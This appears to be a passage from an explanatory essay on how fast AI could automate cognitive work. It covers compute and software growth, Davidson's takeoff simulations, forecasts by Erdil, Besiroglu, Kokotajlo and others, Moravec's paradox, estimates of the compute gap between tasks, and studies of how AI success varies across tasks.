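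Leading developers can still raise their share of the world's AI compute, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of it in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year while the world's total stock tripled. Once the leading developers can no longer raise their share, their training runs can grow only as fast as the chip supply, which currently grows by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year.

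Other estimates of recent growth are lower. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis on an online forum, compares the roughly 24,000 chips used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with a training site of 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. It puts the increase in raw computing power at about 160-fold over four years, or 3.55-fold a year, and forecasts slower growth after 2028.

Slower compute growth would also slow software progress if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, many improvements help mainly at larger scale. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using a model in which investment in compute also produces better algorithms. They studied the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR based on how long people take to do the tasks AI can complete. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates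 from 2019 to 2025, and they derived from their model that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. The model assumes that software cannot rapidly improve itself on fixed hardware.

If spending on training levels off after five years but chips keep improving at the present rate, physical compute would then grow by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

- If software progress continues at threefold a year, effective compute gains 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. In the worked example, the last 46% of tasks then take about seven years.
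- If software progress slows in proportion to compute, effective compute gains only about 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, close to a doubling. The same tasks take about 16 years.

### How long the crossing takes in simulations

Assuming a constant growth rate ignores the effect of automation on growth. Davidson's 2023 results show how large that effect might be. He began with a toy model in which only people do research, as if developers kept improving AI systems but used them only for demonstrations. Effective compute at first grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run. At an average of 0.5, it takes eight years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude.

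Davidson then simulated the economy in more detail. Additional obstacles to human investment lengthened the transition to about 12 years. When the simulation also put AI systems to work on the tasks they could now do, the transition shortened to about five years.

Automation thus made the crossing about 2.5 times as fast, raising the average gain from 0.33 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. AI that can do some research tasks speeds up progress in both algorithms and chips. AI that can do other work raises economic output, which leaves more money for training runs. Both effects grow as AI automates more tasks, so the pace rises during the crossing. An average of 0.8 could mean that the first two orders of magnitude take four years and the last two take one. With evenly spread thresholds, AI would then go from 20% to 60% of tasks in four years and reach 100% a year later. In the worked example,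 by contrast, a slowdown made the last tasks take longest.

Davidson also ran the simulation many times with assumptions drawn at random from plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo analysis). The median time to cross the gap was about three years, compared with five in the best-guess run. It was shorter partly because the median gap was smaller, and partly because the analysis allowed for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work. The 10th percentile was 0.8 years, and the 90th was 12.5 years in Davidson's table but 11 in the text.

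Most crossings of less than a year happened when the gap was small and a much larger share of the world's chips could still be devoted to one training run. Others started with much of AI research already automated. The table covers only simulation runs that reached full automation of cognitive tasks by 2100, so it omits the slowest outcomes. It also leaves out delays in training and deploying AI, and sudden advances that the simulation cannot represent. After adjusting informally for these omissions, Davidson kept the median of three years but gave a 10% chance that the crossing would take more than 20 years.

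Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. An update of the simulation in early 2025 raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, which moved full automation in the central scenario from 2040 to late 2034. The second change was to assume that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson estimated that 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than 1%, so this starting point lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ effective FLOP to about 2 × 10³². Together, the two changes brought the date forward to late 2028.

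Only the faster growth shortens the time needed to cross a given gap. At twelvefold growth a year, four orders of magnitude take just under four years, even without any help from AI. The assumption about the systems of 2024 shifts the whole range of thresholds down, so both the first and last tasks are automated sooner. This assumption is also less certain than the growth rate, because nobody had measured what share of research those systems could automate, and the update gives 1 to 10% as a reasonable range.

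All these simulations spread the thresholds over a moderate range. O'Gara's *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* adds a long tail to Davidson's model, so that some tasks, perhaps those in robotics, need several more orders of magnitude of compute. The table shows how many years pass between the start of double-digit growth in world output and the automation of the last task.

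| Share of tasks in the tail | 3 further orders of magnitude | 6 further | 9 further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| 30% | 8 years | 12 years | 24 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years | 41 years |

Without a tail, the interval is five years. Adding a tail moves the start of rapid growth only from 2035 to 2037 or 2038, but it can delay the end by decades.

The right-hand column also shows that the time depends on the share of tasks in the tail as well as its length. A tail of nine orders of magnitude adds ten years if it contains 10% of tasks and 36 years if it contains half of them. Effective compute grows by roughly 0.9 orders of magnitude a year across the tail in the first case and 0.25 in the second. AI that can do 90% of tasks greatly accelerates research and economic growth, while with AI that can do only half, both still depend much more on human work. A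 few very hard tasks therefore cause less delay than their thresholds suggest.

O'Gara considers the longest delays unlikely. Full automation usually comes less than ten years after double-digit growth begins if training requirements fall within the range that Cotra found reasonable.

*GATE* gives results of a similar size. Even with modest returns to hardware and software research, it projects that the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades of 2025. It projects that the economic gains would arrive over roughly one decade, with growth 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. The two-decade figure is longer because it includes the wait before automation takes off.

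These figures may overstate the speed of automation. With its default settings, *GATE* immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. The model also leaves out most of the lead times for data centers and chip factories. But it leaves out progress in other technologies too, which would add to growth.

### When would the last task fall?

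The date of full automation gives little indication of how long the process takes. Davidson's analysis had a median date of 2043 for AI able to do all cognitive tasks, and a median of three years for AI to go from being able to do a fifth of them to all of them. So in a typical run, AI can do less than a fifth of cognitive work until about 2040. A forecaster who expects AI to take over the same tasks at a steady rate from now on could also name 2043, but would expect far more automation in the next decade.

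Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, another co-founder of Mechanize who had worked at Epoch AI, made one of the best-known forecasts of late automation. In the April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil said he expected AI that could replace any remote worker around 2045. He meant AI that could do "literally everything" people can do remotely. Besiroglu suggested a date about five years earlier. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of 20 years and a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten. Both forecasts concern the last remote task, so they allow for AI doing most remote work well before then.

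Besiroglu argued partly from past progress. Over the previous decade, AI had gained one major ability about every three years, or every three orders of magnitude of compute. Game playing came first, then language, then abstract reasoning and programming. Replacing remote workers might require several more abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects, acting independently, and handling images, sound and text together. If rapid scaling can continue for only three or four more orders of magnitude, it would add about one of these at the past rate. The argument depends heavily on how one counts abilities. Patel objected that developers had added reasoning to existing language models with a small fraction of their total compute.

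Erdil also extrapolated the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA to roughly $20 trillion a year, which is what the world pays people for work they could do remotely. If the revenue grew by a constant percentage, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion in annualized revenue each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries. Erdil expected something in between. A precedent is the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly after the dot-com boom.

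Erdil's most distinctive argument compares the world's inference compute with the computation in human brains. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil estimated they were only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at work such as online research, where AI must plan and act. If this advantage keeps shrinking as AI takes on harder tasks, the first systems able to do all remote work may need at least as much compute as the brains of the people they replace. Erdil therefore thought the natural date to expect such systems was when AI's total inference compute exceeds that of all human brains.

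The calculation goes as follows.

- A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 8 billion people have roughly 8 × 10²⁴ between them.
- At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data center chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to 4 million brains.
- If chip prices follow their trend, a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then provide about 10²⁶ operations a second, more than ten times the total for human brains.

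The date depends mainly on spending. Matching all human brains would require about 2,000 times the computing capacity of late 2024. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, capacity would reach that level in a little over eight years, around 2033. But a dollar buys only 49% more chip performance each year, so spending would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year to sustain that rate. The world spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's chips in 2024, and it would have to spend around $7 trillion a year by 2033. Someone who thinks investors will pay that much can accept Erdil's comparison and still expect parity a decade earlier.

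The comparison also depends on how much a chip or a brain accomplishes with each operation. If a brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second instead of 10¹⁵, parity comes two and a half years sooner at the same growth rate. Chips have also become better suited to running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take five years.

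Erdil defended the comparison by noting that in 2025 AI earned about $10,000 a year for each NVIDIA H100 or equivalent top-end chip. That is roughly world economic output per person, so AI was not yet producing far more value with its computing power than people were with theirs. Erdil acknowledged that this could change, because developers can train a model once and copy it, and companies can use it to replace their most productive workers first.

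Forecasts have changed considerably, mostly toward earlier dates. In 2023, *AI Timelines*, by Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, reported estimates of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. By April 2025, Erdil's median had moved about 18 years earlier, even though the new target was stricter. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in November 2026, Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave a median of 2040 for full automation and expected AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online store, by the end of 2027. In the 2025 interview, Besiroglu had said that his own expectations would change substantially if AI finished a game it had never seen before.

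Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, expects full automation much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless developers or governments deliberately slow it down. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, largely because AI was already helping. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecast AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

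| Forecast made | Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | About 2027 (median) |
| 2023 | Cotra | The same | About 2036 (median) |
| 2023 | Erdil | The same | About 2063 (median) |
| April 2025 | Erdil | AI can do all remote work | About 2045 (median) |
| April 2025 | Besiroglu | The same | About 2040 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
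| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

The events differ enough that a gap of a few years between rows may mean little. For instance, white-collar work excludes most physical labor, and AI that matches every expert may still be too expensive or scarce to replace them all.

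Each forecast date implies a limit on how much more effective compute the hardest tasks can need. At fifteenfold growth a year, effective compute gains only about 1.4 orders of magnitude between November 2026 and the end of 2027. AI will be able to do all white-collar work by then only if the hardest of it needs no more than that gain over today's systems, or if progress accelerates sharply. Lifland and colleagues expect it to accelerate, because they think AI will take over AI research. If effective compute instead grows fifteenfold a year for five years and then doubles each year, it gains a little over eight orders of magnitude by 2040. Erdil's median is therefore consistent with a wide spread of thresholds, even if fast growth ends early in the 2030s.

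## Why would some tasks need far more compute than others?

Erdil predicts a late date for full automation largely because he thinks the remaining tasks are much harder for AI than those it can already do. The usual explanation for such differences begins with evolution, which has refined the human brain for some kinds of work far longer than for others.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. The general claim that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed the pattern to how long each skill has been evolving. The sensory and motor parts of the brain reflect about a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People see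 and walk so well that they don't notice how difficult these tasks are, and reasoning seems difficult because they are not very good at it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, found this explanation incomplete because basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argued that evolution improves a skill greatly only if it has had a long time to do so and better performance helps an animal reproduce. Vision and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning is too recent to meet the first. Communicating well brings little advantage when the rest of the species communicates badly, so there was little pressure to improve it until human culture began to develop rapidly.

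The human genome is too small to store these skills in finished form. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and recording the strength of each would take roughly 100 terabytes, while the genome holds about 400 megabytes. Genes can specify little more than the brain's layout, the way it learns and some basic instincts. Evolution therefore produced a learning system, which each person trains over a lifetime. The brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so training to that age takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

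Leading AI systems already use at least that much training compute and far more data. Erdil reasoned that they would be superhuman if their algorithms were as good as the brain's. The brain must therefore have better algorithms for some tasks, though not for all, since no person can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them. Where evolution has given the brain much better algorithms, AI needs extra compute or data to match it. Data can make up the difference in language, because AI can train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but there is no comparable record of people using their hands.

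Erdil also suggested how to recognize the tasks on which the brain has this lead. If evolution has heavily optimized a skill, nearly everyone should be about equally good at it. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett used chess as a contrast. Computers needed about five orders of magnitude of progress in hardware and software to go from average club player to world champion. People with similar brains cover that whole range, which suggests that evolution never optimized the brain for chess. But almost everyone can assemble furniture or change a plan when circumstances change. Erdil expects such abilities to be harder for AI, although he accepts that the rule has exceptions.

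The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in early 2026, he pointed out that nobody has tested it on a representative set of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers rarely discuss these tasks and concentrate on those that are easy for one and hard for the other, so tasks that are hard for people seem to be easy for computers, and vice versa.

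This is a serious objection to using the paradox to make forecasts, but it does little to weaken the idea that tasks differ widely in the compute they need. They can differ enormously whether or not the tasks people find easy are the hard ones for machines. Narayanan's history of computer vision even fits the compute-based view quite well. Vision was a standard example of a hard task until about 2012, when researchers began running deep learning on graphics chips and performance rose dramatically, though the main ideas of deep learning dated from the 1980s. Robotics could improve just as suddenly, which is why Narayanan thinks the paradox offers false comfort to people who work with their hands.

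### Has the predicted order held up?

In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would automate the following kinds of work relatively early:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that requires no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely

Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later because their work requires perception and dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but Erdil left them out of this group because their jobs require little of either.

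AI has progressed in mathematics even faster than Erdil expected. In the podcast with Barnett, he said he had thought AI would take about twice as long to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes further proofs that followed in quick succession.

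Programming and AI research also fit the prediction. In 2020, models were worse than almost any human programmer, but by 2025 they were among the best in programming competitions. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI now contributes substantially to AI research. Whole jobs have proved harder to automate. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel said it was "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities.

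Physical work has come later, as Erdil predicted. In his November 2026 debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil expected AI to control robots well enough by the end of 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right, laundry folding will come about a year after the Riemann hypothesis. At fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute, that gap is only 1.2 orders of magnitude. The full range is wider, because plumbing and surgery are much harder than folding laundry, but tasks can be automated in a dramatic-looking order even when the compute they need differs fairly modestly.

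The successes are weaker evidence for the evolutionary explanation than they seem. AI was already improving quickly at mathematics and programming when Erdil wrote, so these were the safest predictions on the list. Narayanan's alternative explanation, that AI does best where it can check its answers, also accounts for the successes, since computers can check proofs and run programs. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but nobody can give an AI instant and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. Writing novels and management would be a better test, because both are recent in evolutionary terms and a computer cannot easily judge the results. Erdil's account suggests that AI should master both early, except that data on management is scarce, while Narayanan's suggests that it should struggle with them.

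Neither explanation gives a number of orders of magnitude. For that, a forecaster has to compare how much compute different abilities take.

### How large is the gap?

Davidson's best guess is that the effective FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude, based on eight considerations. His full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each from 1 to 5. The table separates the measurements from the guesses.

| Consideration | Measurement or established fact | Guess | Suggested gap (orders of magnitude) | Weight |
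|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | Largest training run by 2022: about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP | At most 12 | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Rough estimates of the AI market | AI reaches the 20% mark only above 10²⁷ FLOP, probably 10²⁸ | At most 8 or 9 | 3 |
| Differences between domains | Benchmark scores and the training compute of several systems | Real work varies more than benchmarks do | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
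| Progress within one domain | Go ratings; compute used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 | How many more such steps the gap contains | About 5 | 3 |
| Task horizon | None | AGI needs training on much longer tasks | More than 5 | 2 |
| Animal brains | Numbers of neurons and synapses | Which animal could do 20% of cognitive tasks | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Human brains | Correlation between brain volume and IQ | The correlation holds for brains ten times as large | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
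| Difficulty of automating part of a job | None | How much this delays the 20% mark | Smaller | 4 |

With these weights, the five direct estimates average about 4.2, close to Davidson's figure. But the weights are also guesses, and turning nearly any of the measurements into an estimate of the gap requires large assumptions.

Davidson estimated the compute gap between language tasks by comparing GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute to train, and he added a factor of three for better algorithms, for a total step of about 2.5 orders of magnitude. After trying both models, he guessed that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more steps of that size to do all of them. That makes five orders of magnitude, which he lowered to four because developers had since learned to use training compute more efficiently. The number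 of steps is his impression, though the size of each step is reasonably well known.

Benchmarks offer a slightly firmer comparison. The researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of successive GPT models on a range of tests and found that models would reach 90% on the first test with about four or five orders of magnitude less compute than on the last. Davidson reduced this gap to three, partly because one of the tests closely resembled the models' training. He then added two, almost half of the resulting five, because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, which makes benchmarks more alike than real work tasks are.

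Differences between kinds of AI could widen the gap. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly by trial and error, took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1, a language model of similar size, took about 10¹⁹. If some tasks require training like AlphaStar's and others like GPT-1's, their thresholds could differ by four orders of magnitude for that reason alone.

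Evidence from human brain size suggests a much smaller gap. Davidson estimated from studies of people that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times as large takes about 24 successive 10% increases, which would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times as large also needs ten times as much data, and therefore about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. With less cautious assumptions, it falls to half an order of magnitude. This extrapolates far beyond the measurements, since no human brain is close to ten times the normal size.

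Brain comparisons also leave out AI's uneven strengths. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. Because software can excel at one task while failing at nearly everything else, it may do a fifth of the world's work long before it resembles even a weak general worker. Davidson therefore treated the estimates from biology as too low.

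Task horizon, the length of activity AI needs to learn from each example, suggests a larger gap by contrast. If AI can learn easy tasks from feedback after ten seconds but needs a month of activity for each example of a hard one, the hard tasks take about five orders of magnitude more compute. With horizons of one second and one year, the difference is 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson gave this argument low weight because AI might not need such long examples, and because researchers dispute whether task horizon is a useful concept.

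The last consideration in the table concerns jobs. In Davidson's illustration there are 100 small tasks, every job uses 90 of them, and employers can use AI in a job only once it can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the small tasks in random order, the typical job isn't automated at all until AI can do about 89 of the 100, and full automation follows soon afterward. This doesn't change how far apart the thresholds of the small tasks are, but it delays AI that employers can readily use in 20% of cognitive work, so the gap that Davidson measures shrinks.

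His estimate also depends on how much compute AGI needs. He favors a gap of two or three orders of magnitude if AGI needs 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and five or six if it needs 10³⁸ or more. In 2023 nobody had directly measured the gap for real work, so four orders of magnitude is best read as an informed but very uncertain judgment.

### Counting major abilities

In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu gave a different argument that compute requirements vary widely between tasks. He argued that AI had gained one major ability for every three orders of magnitude of training compute. At that rate, the three or four further orders of magnitude that the world could probably afford would bring only about one more.

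The count may be arbitrary. Besiroglu treated chess, Go and the video game Dota as one ability, game playing. Someone who counted them separately, and did the same for translation, coding and mathematics, might find nine abilities over the same period, or about one per order of magnitude of compute. At that rate, three or four more orders of magnitude would bring three or four more abilities.

However, that person should divide the abilities AI still lacks just as finely. If each of Besiroglu's three examples, such as staying coherent over long projects, also splits into three, nine abilities remain and the forecast hardly changes. The forecast depends on how much AI still has to learn as a fraction of what it has already learned, which nobody has a way to measure. Nine or ten orders of magnitude of compute brought AI to its early 2025 level, so three or four more are enough only if that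 fraction is at most about 40%.

Erdil thought people underestimate how much a job involves. A travel agent books flights and hotels, for example, but that is only a small part of the work. Patel replied that the rest of what people do on a computer consists of things like booking a flight. Erdil answered that everything people do likewise consists of moving parts of the body, and the hard part is putting the movements together.

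Software progress weakens the argument somewhat, because Besiroglu counted only physical compute, while algorithms also improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they added nearly five orders of magnitude of effective compute over a decade, on top of the nine or ten from hardware and spending. The three abilities would then have taken about 14 orders of magnitude. Another decade with the same software progress but only 3.5 orders of magnitude from physical compute would provide about eight, enough for one or two more abilities.

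The historical pattern may also reflect researchers' interests as much as compute. More compute would not have taught English to the systems that mastered Go, because they were not early versions of today's language models. The sequence from games to language to reasoning reflects changes of method as well as growth in compute, and a future change of method could come before compute grows by another factor of 1,000.

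### Could one general learner do everything?

The best reason to doubt that compute thresholds differ widely is that human brains of nearly the same design learn very different jobs. The genome is far too small to contain instructions for being a lawyer, a nurse or an electrician, so people acquire these skills through the same general learning system. Each person's brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP by the age of 30.

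Learning a new job adds very little to the compute a person's brain has already used. Ten thousand hours of practice, about five years of full-time work, takes roughly 4 × 10²² operations at 10¹⁵ a second. That is about 4% of the 10²⁴ operations the same brain has performed by age 30, or less than 0.02 orders of magnitude. For a learner like the brain, the thresholds for nearly all jobs are almost identical. The wide spread would then come from today's algorithms, which someone could replace, rather than from the tasks. Since leading AI systems already use at least as much compute as a brain, a developer who found a comparable algorithm might not need larger data centers to use it, and AI could cross most of the remaining thresholds at once.

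One reply is that jobs look equally learnable to people because people created them. No human job requires reading 50,000 words in ten seconds, but many require hands and eyes. An AI with different strengths would learn some of these jobs much more easily than others. This explains why the compute needed should vary between tasks for learners unlike the brain, but it doesn't rule out a learner that matches the brain on everything and keeps the advantages of a computer.

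Today's AI does not pick up skills on the job as a person would. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that developers were teaching models skills one at a time. For instance, companies build training environments in which a model practices using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. As long as developers have to supply each skill separately, AI's abilities will depend on which skills have good training data, and tasks will be automated at different times.

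Yet Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Someone can consistently believe that current AI learns skills piecemeal and that a general learner will arrive before current AI has learned them all. Automation would then begin gradually and end abruptly, so a gradual start is, by itself, weak evidence against the general-learner objection.

In the 2025 interview, Patel argued that language models might already contain most of what a general learner needs. Training on internet text had given them a broad base, and about 1% more compute had turned them into competent chatbots. Adding reasoning had taken similarly little compute. He asked why operating a computer over long periods should be different.

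Besiroglu answered that these steps looked easy only because of the work that preceded them. In 2015, a reasoning model would have required tens of thousands of chips, a training set of internet scale and much more efficient ways to run the result. Someone could have made Patel's argument about AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go, by claiming that it lacked only some text and context. Erdil recalled that researchers tried to extend its methods to mathematics without much success. Patel thought the situation was different because researchers now have a foundation for general reasoning that they lacked in 2015.

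The 1% figure can support either side. Adding 1% to a training run increases it by only 0.004 orders of magnitude, so chat and reasoning require little extra compute once the base model exists. But the threshold for reasoning includes the compute used to train the base model. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), writing out intermediate steps began to help only in models with about 100 billion parameters. If the same extra training achieves little in a small model, then the ability comes mostly from the base model's scale, and the extra training only brings it out. Testing whether thresholds lie close together would require giving the same extra training to base models of many sizes and recording which abilities appear at each size.

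A language model can also have knowledge that it fails to use. Claude could explain how to get through Mount Moon, an early stage of the video game *Pokémon Red*, but still got stuck there for 48 hours when it played. Patel thought developers only had to connect the knowledge to the actions, but Erdil doubted that this would be easy. In 2026, Erdil forecast that AI would beat any game on Steam within about a year, which suggests that making this connection has been easier than he expected.

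### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

People who follow AI closely often see an ability appear suddenly, which seems hard to reconcile with gradual automation. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described more than 100 "emergent" abilities that large language models had and small ones lacked. For instance, the ability to solve arithmetic problems after seeing a few examples appeared at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute.

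Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 95%. If errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right jumps from 11% to 60%. Scores that give partial credit rise smoothly. The choice of scoring matters less for automation than for the science of learning, because a partly correct number is of little use to an employer who needs the whole number.

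Real jumps are also compatible with smooth overall progress. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which it either has or lacks. They called these skills quanta. A network learns the most frequently useful ones first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

frequency of the *k*th skill ∝ *k*^−(α + 1)

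Once a network has learned the *n* most common skills, its remaining avoidable error comes from the rarer ones. Their frequencies add up to a total proportional to *n*^−α, so the error follows a smooth curve even though the network learns each skill in a single jump.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks came up much more often than others. The networks learned each task suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average error fell smoothly as the networks or datasets grew.

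The results for language were less clear. Michaud and colleagues also studied how well the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes, predicted individual words and word pieces. A few predictions improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several. That could mean that most predictions draw on many skills, or that learning is gradual. The researchers said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

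Later work has found more jumps beneath smooth averages. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tracked how a model's error changed on individual examples and along different directions in its parameters. For a model trained to add three-digit numbers, this showed when the model learned to carry a digit, which was not visible in the error curves for individual examples. They found similar breakthroughs in a model trained on English.

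In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured the smoothing directly by training a network on 64 tasks like those of Michaud and colleagues. The average error took 22.6 times as long to fall as the error on the median task. Task frequency explained much of the order in which the network learned the tasks, but a skill also became easier to learn once the network had learned its components. To compute *x*⁸, for example, a network can first learn to square a number and then do it three times. Learning one skill can therefore lower the thresholds of several others, which a model with independent, fixed thresholds cannot represent.

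The theory remains unsettled. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly error falls during training. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu explains smooth progress without discrete skills. In this account, a network stores more features than it has room for, so they interfere with one another, but less so in larger networks. Smooth overall progress therefore does not prove that a network learns individual skills abruptly.

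If the quantization model is right, one reason tasks differ so widely in the compute they need is that some skills are much rarer than others. If a network must see a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, a skill that comes up a thousand times less often needs a thousand times as much data. A network with more skills also has to be larger. With compute measured as network size times data, and with the exponent that fits the Pythia models (α = 0.083), learning ten times as many skills takes about 120 times the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 9% of the remaining error. This has the same form as Korinek and Suh's endless tail, in which every tenfold increase automates a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks. The 9% figure applies only to predicting text, since skills that rarely matter there, such as a plumber's, may be worth a great deal in the economy.

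Most work needs several skills together, so AI can gain skills steadily while its ability to do whole jobs advances unevenly. Suppose the compute needed for individual skills is spread evenly across eight orders of magnitude. If every task needs just one skill, the middle 80% of tasks become possible over 6.4 orders of magnitude. If every task needs ten skills chosen at random, AI can do a task only once it has the hardest of the ten, and the middle 80% of tasks become possible within 1.6 orders of magnitude near the top of the range. In an economy with both kinds of task, AI would take over simple work throughout the growth in compute and most complex work close to the end.

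## How widely do current AI systems differ from task to task?

If tasks differ widely in the compute they need, any one AI system should do some of them well and fail at others. Researchers can look for this pattern by giving the same models many kinds of work and comparing how often they succeed, even without knowing how much compute any task needs. The results range from fairly even ability across thousands of written tasks to failure on most freelance projects, partly because researchers define work so differently from one test to the next.

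### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested language models on written work from nearly every kind of occupation. They started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 on which a language model might save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers. People who had worked in the relevant occupation rated the answers without knowing that AI had written them. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

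Raters thought a manager would accept 60% of the answers without edits. They judged 49.7% to be at least as good as an average worker's, including 27% that were better.

The main question was how success changes with the length of a task, meaning the time a person needs to do it. The table shows a flat curve and a steep one, both with 60% success on one-hour tasks. The flat curve has the slope Mertens and colleagues found, and the steep one has the slope they calculated from METR's data on programming and research tasks.

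| Time a person needs | Success, flat curve | Success, steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

If a model's success rate falls very steeply as tasks get longer, the model can do nearly every task below a certain length and almost none above it. A better model raises that limit, and AI quickly goes from failing to succeeding at the tasks just beyond the old one, like a "crashing wave". Tasks of different lengths would then have clearly different compute thresholds. If the success rate barely changes with length, a better model raises success on short and long tasks by similar amounts, like a rising tide, and a task's length is a poor guide to its compute threshold.

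Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. They thought the kind of work was a more likely explanation than errors in the reported task lengths. METR's tasks tend to have one right outcome, such as finding a subtle bug, while much office work can be done well in many ways. Errors in the reported lengths could also flatten the curve, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

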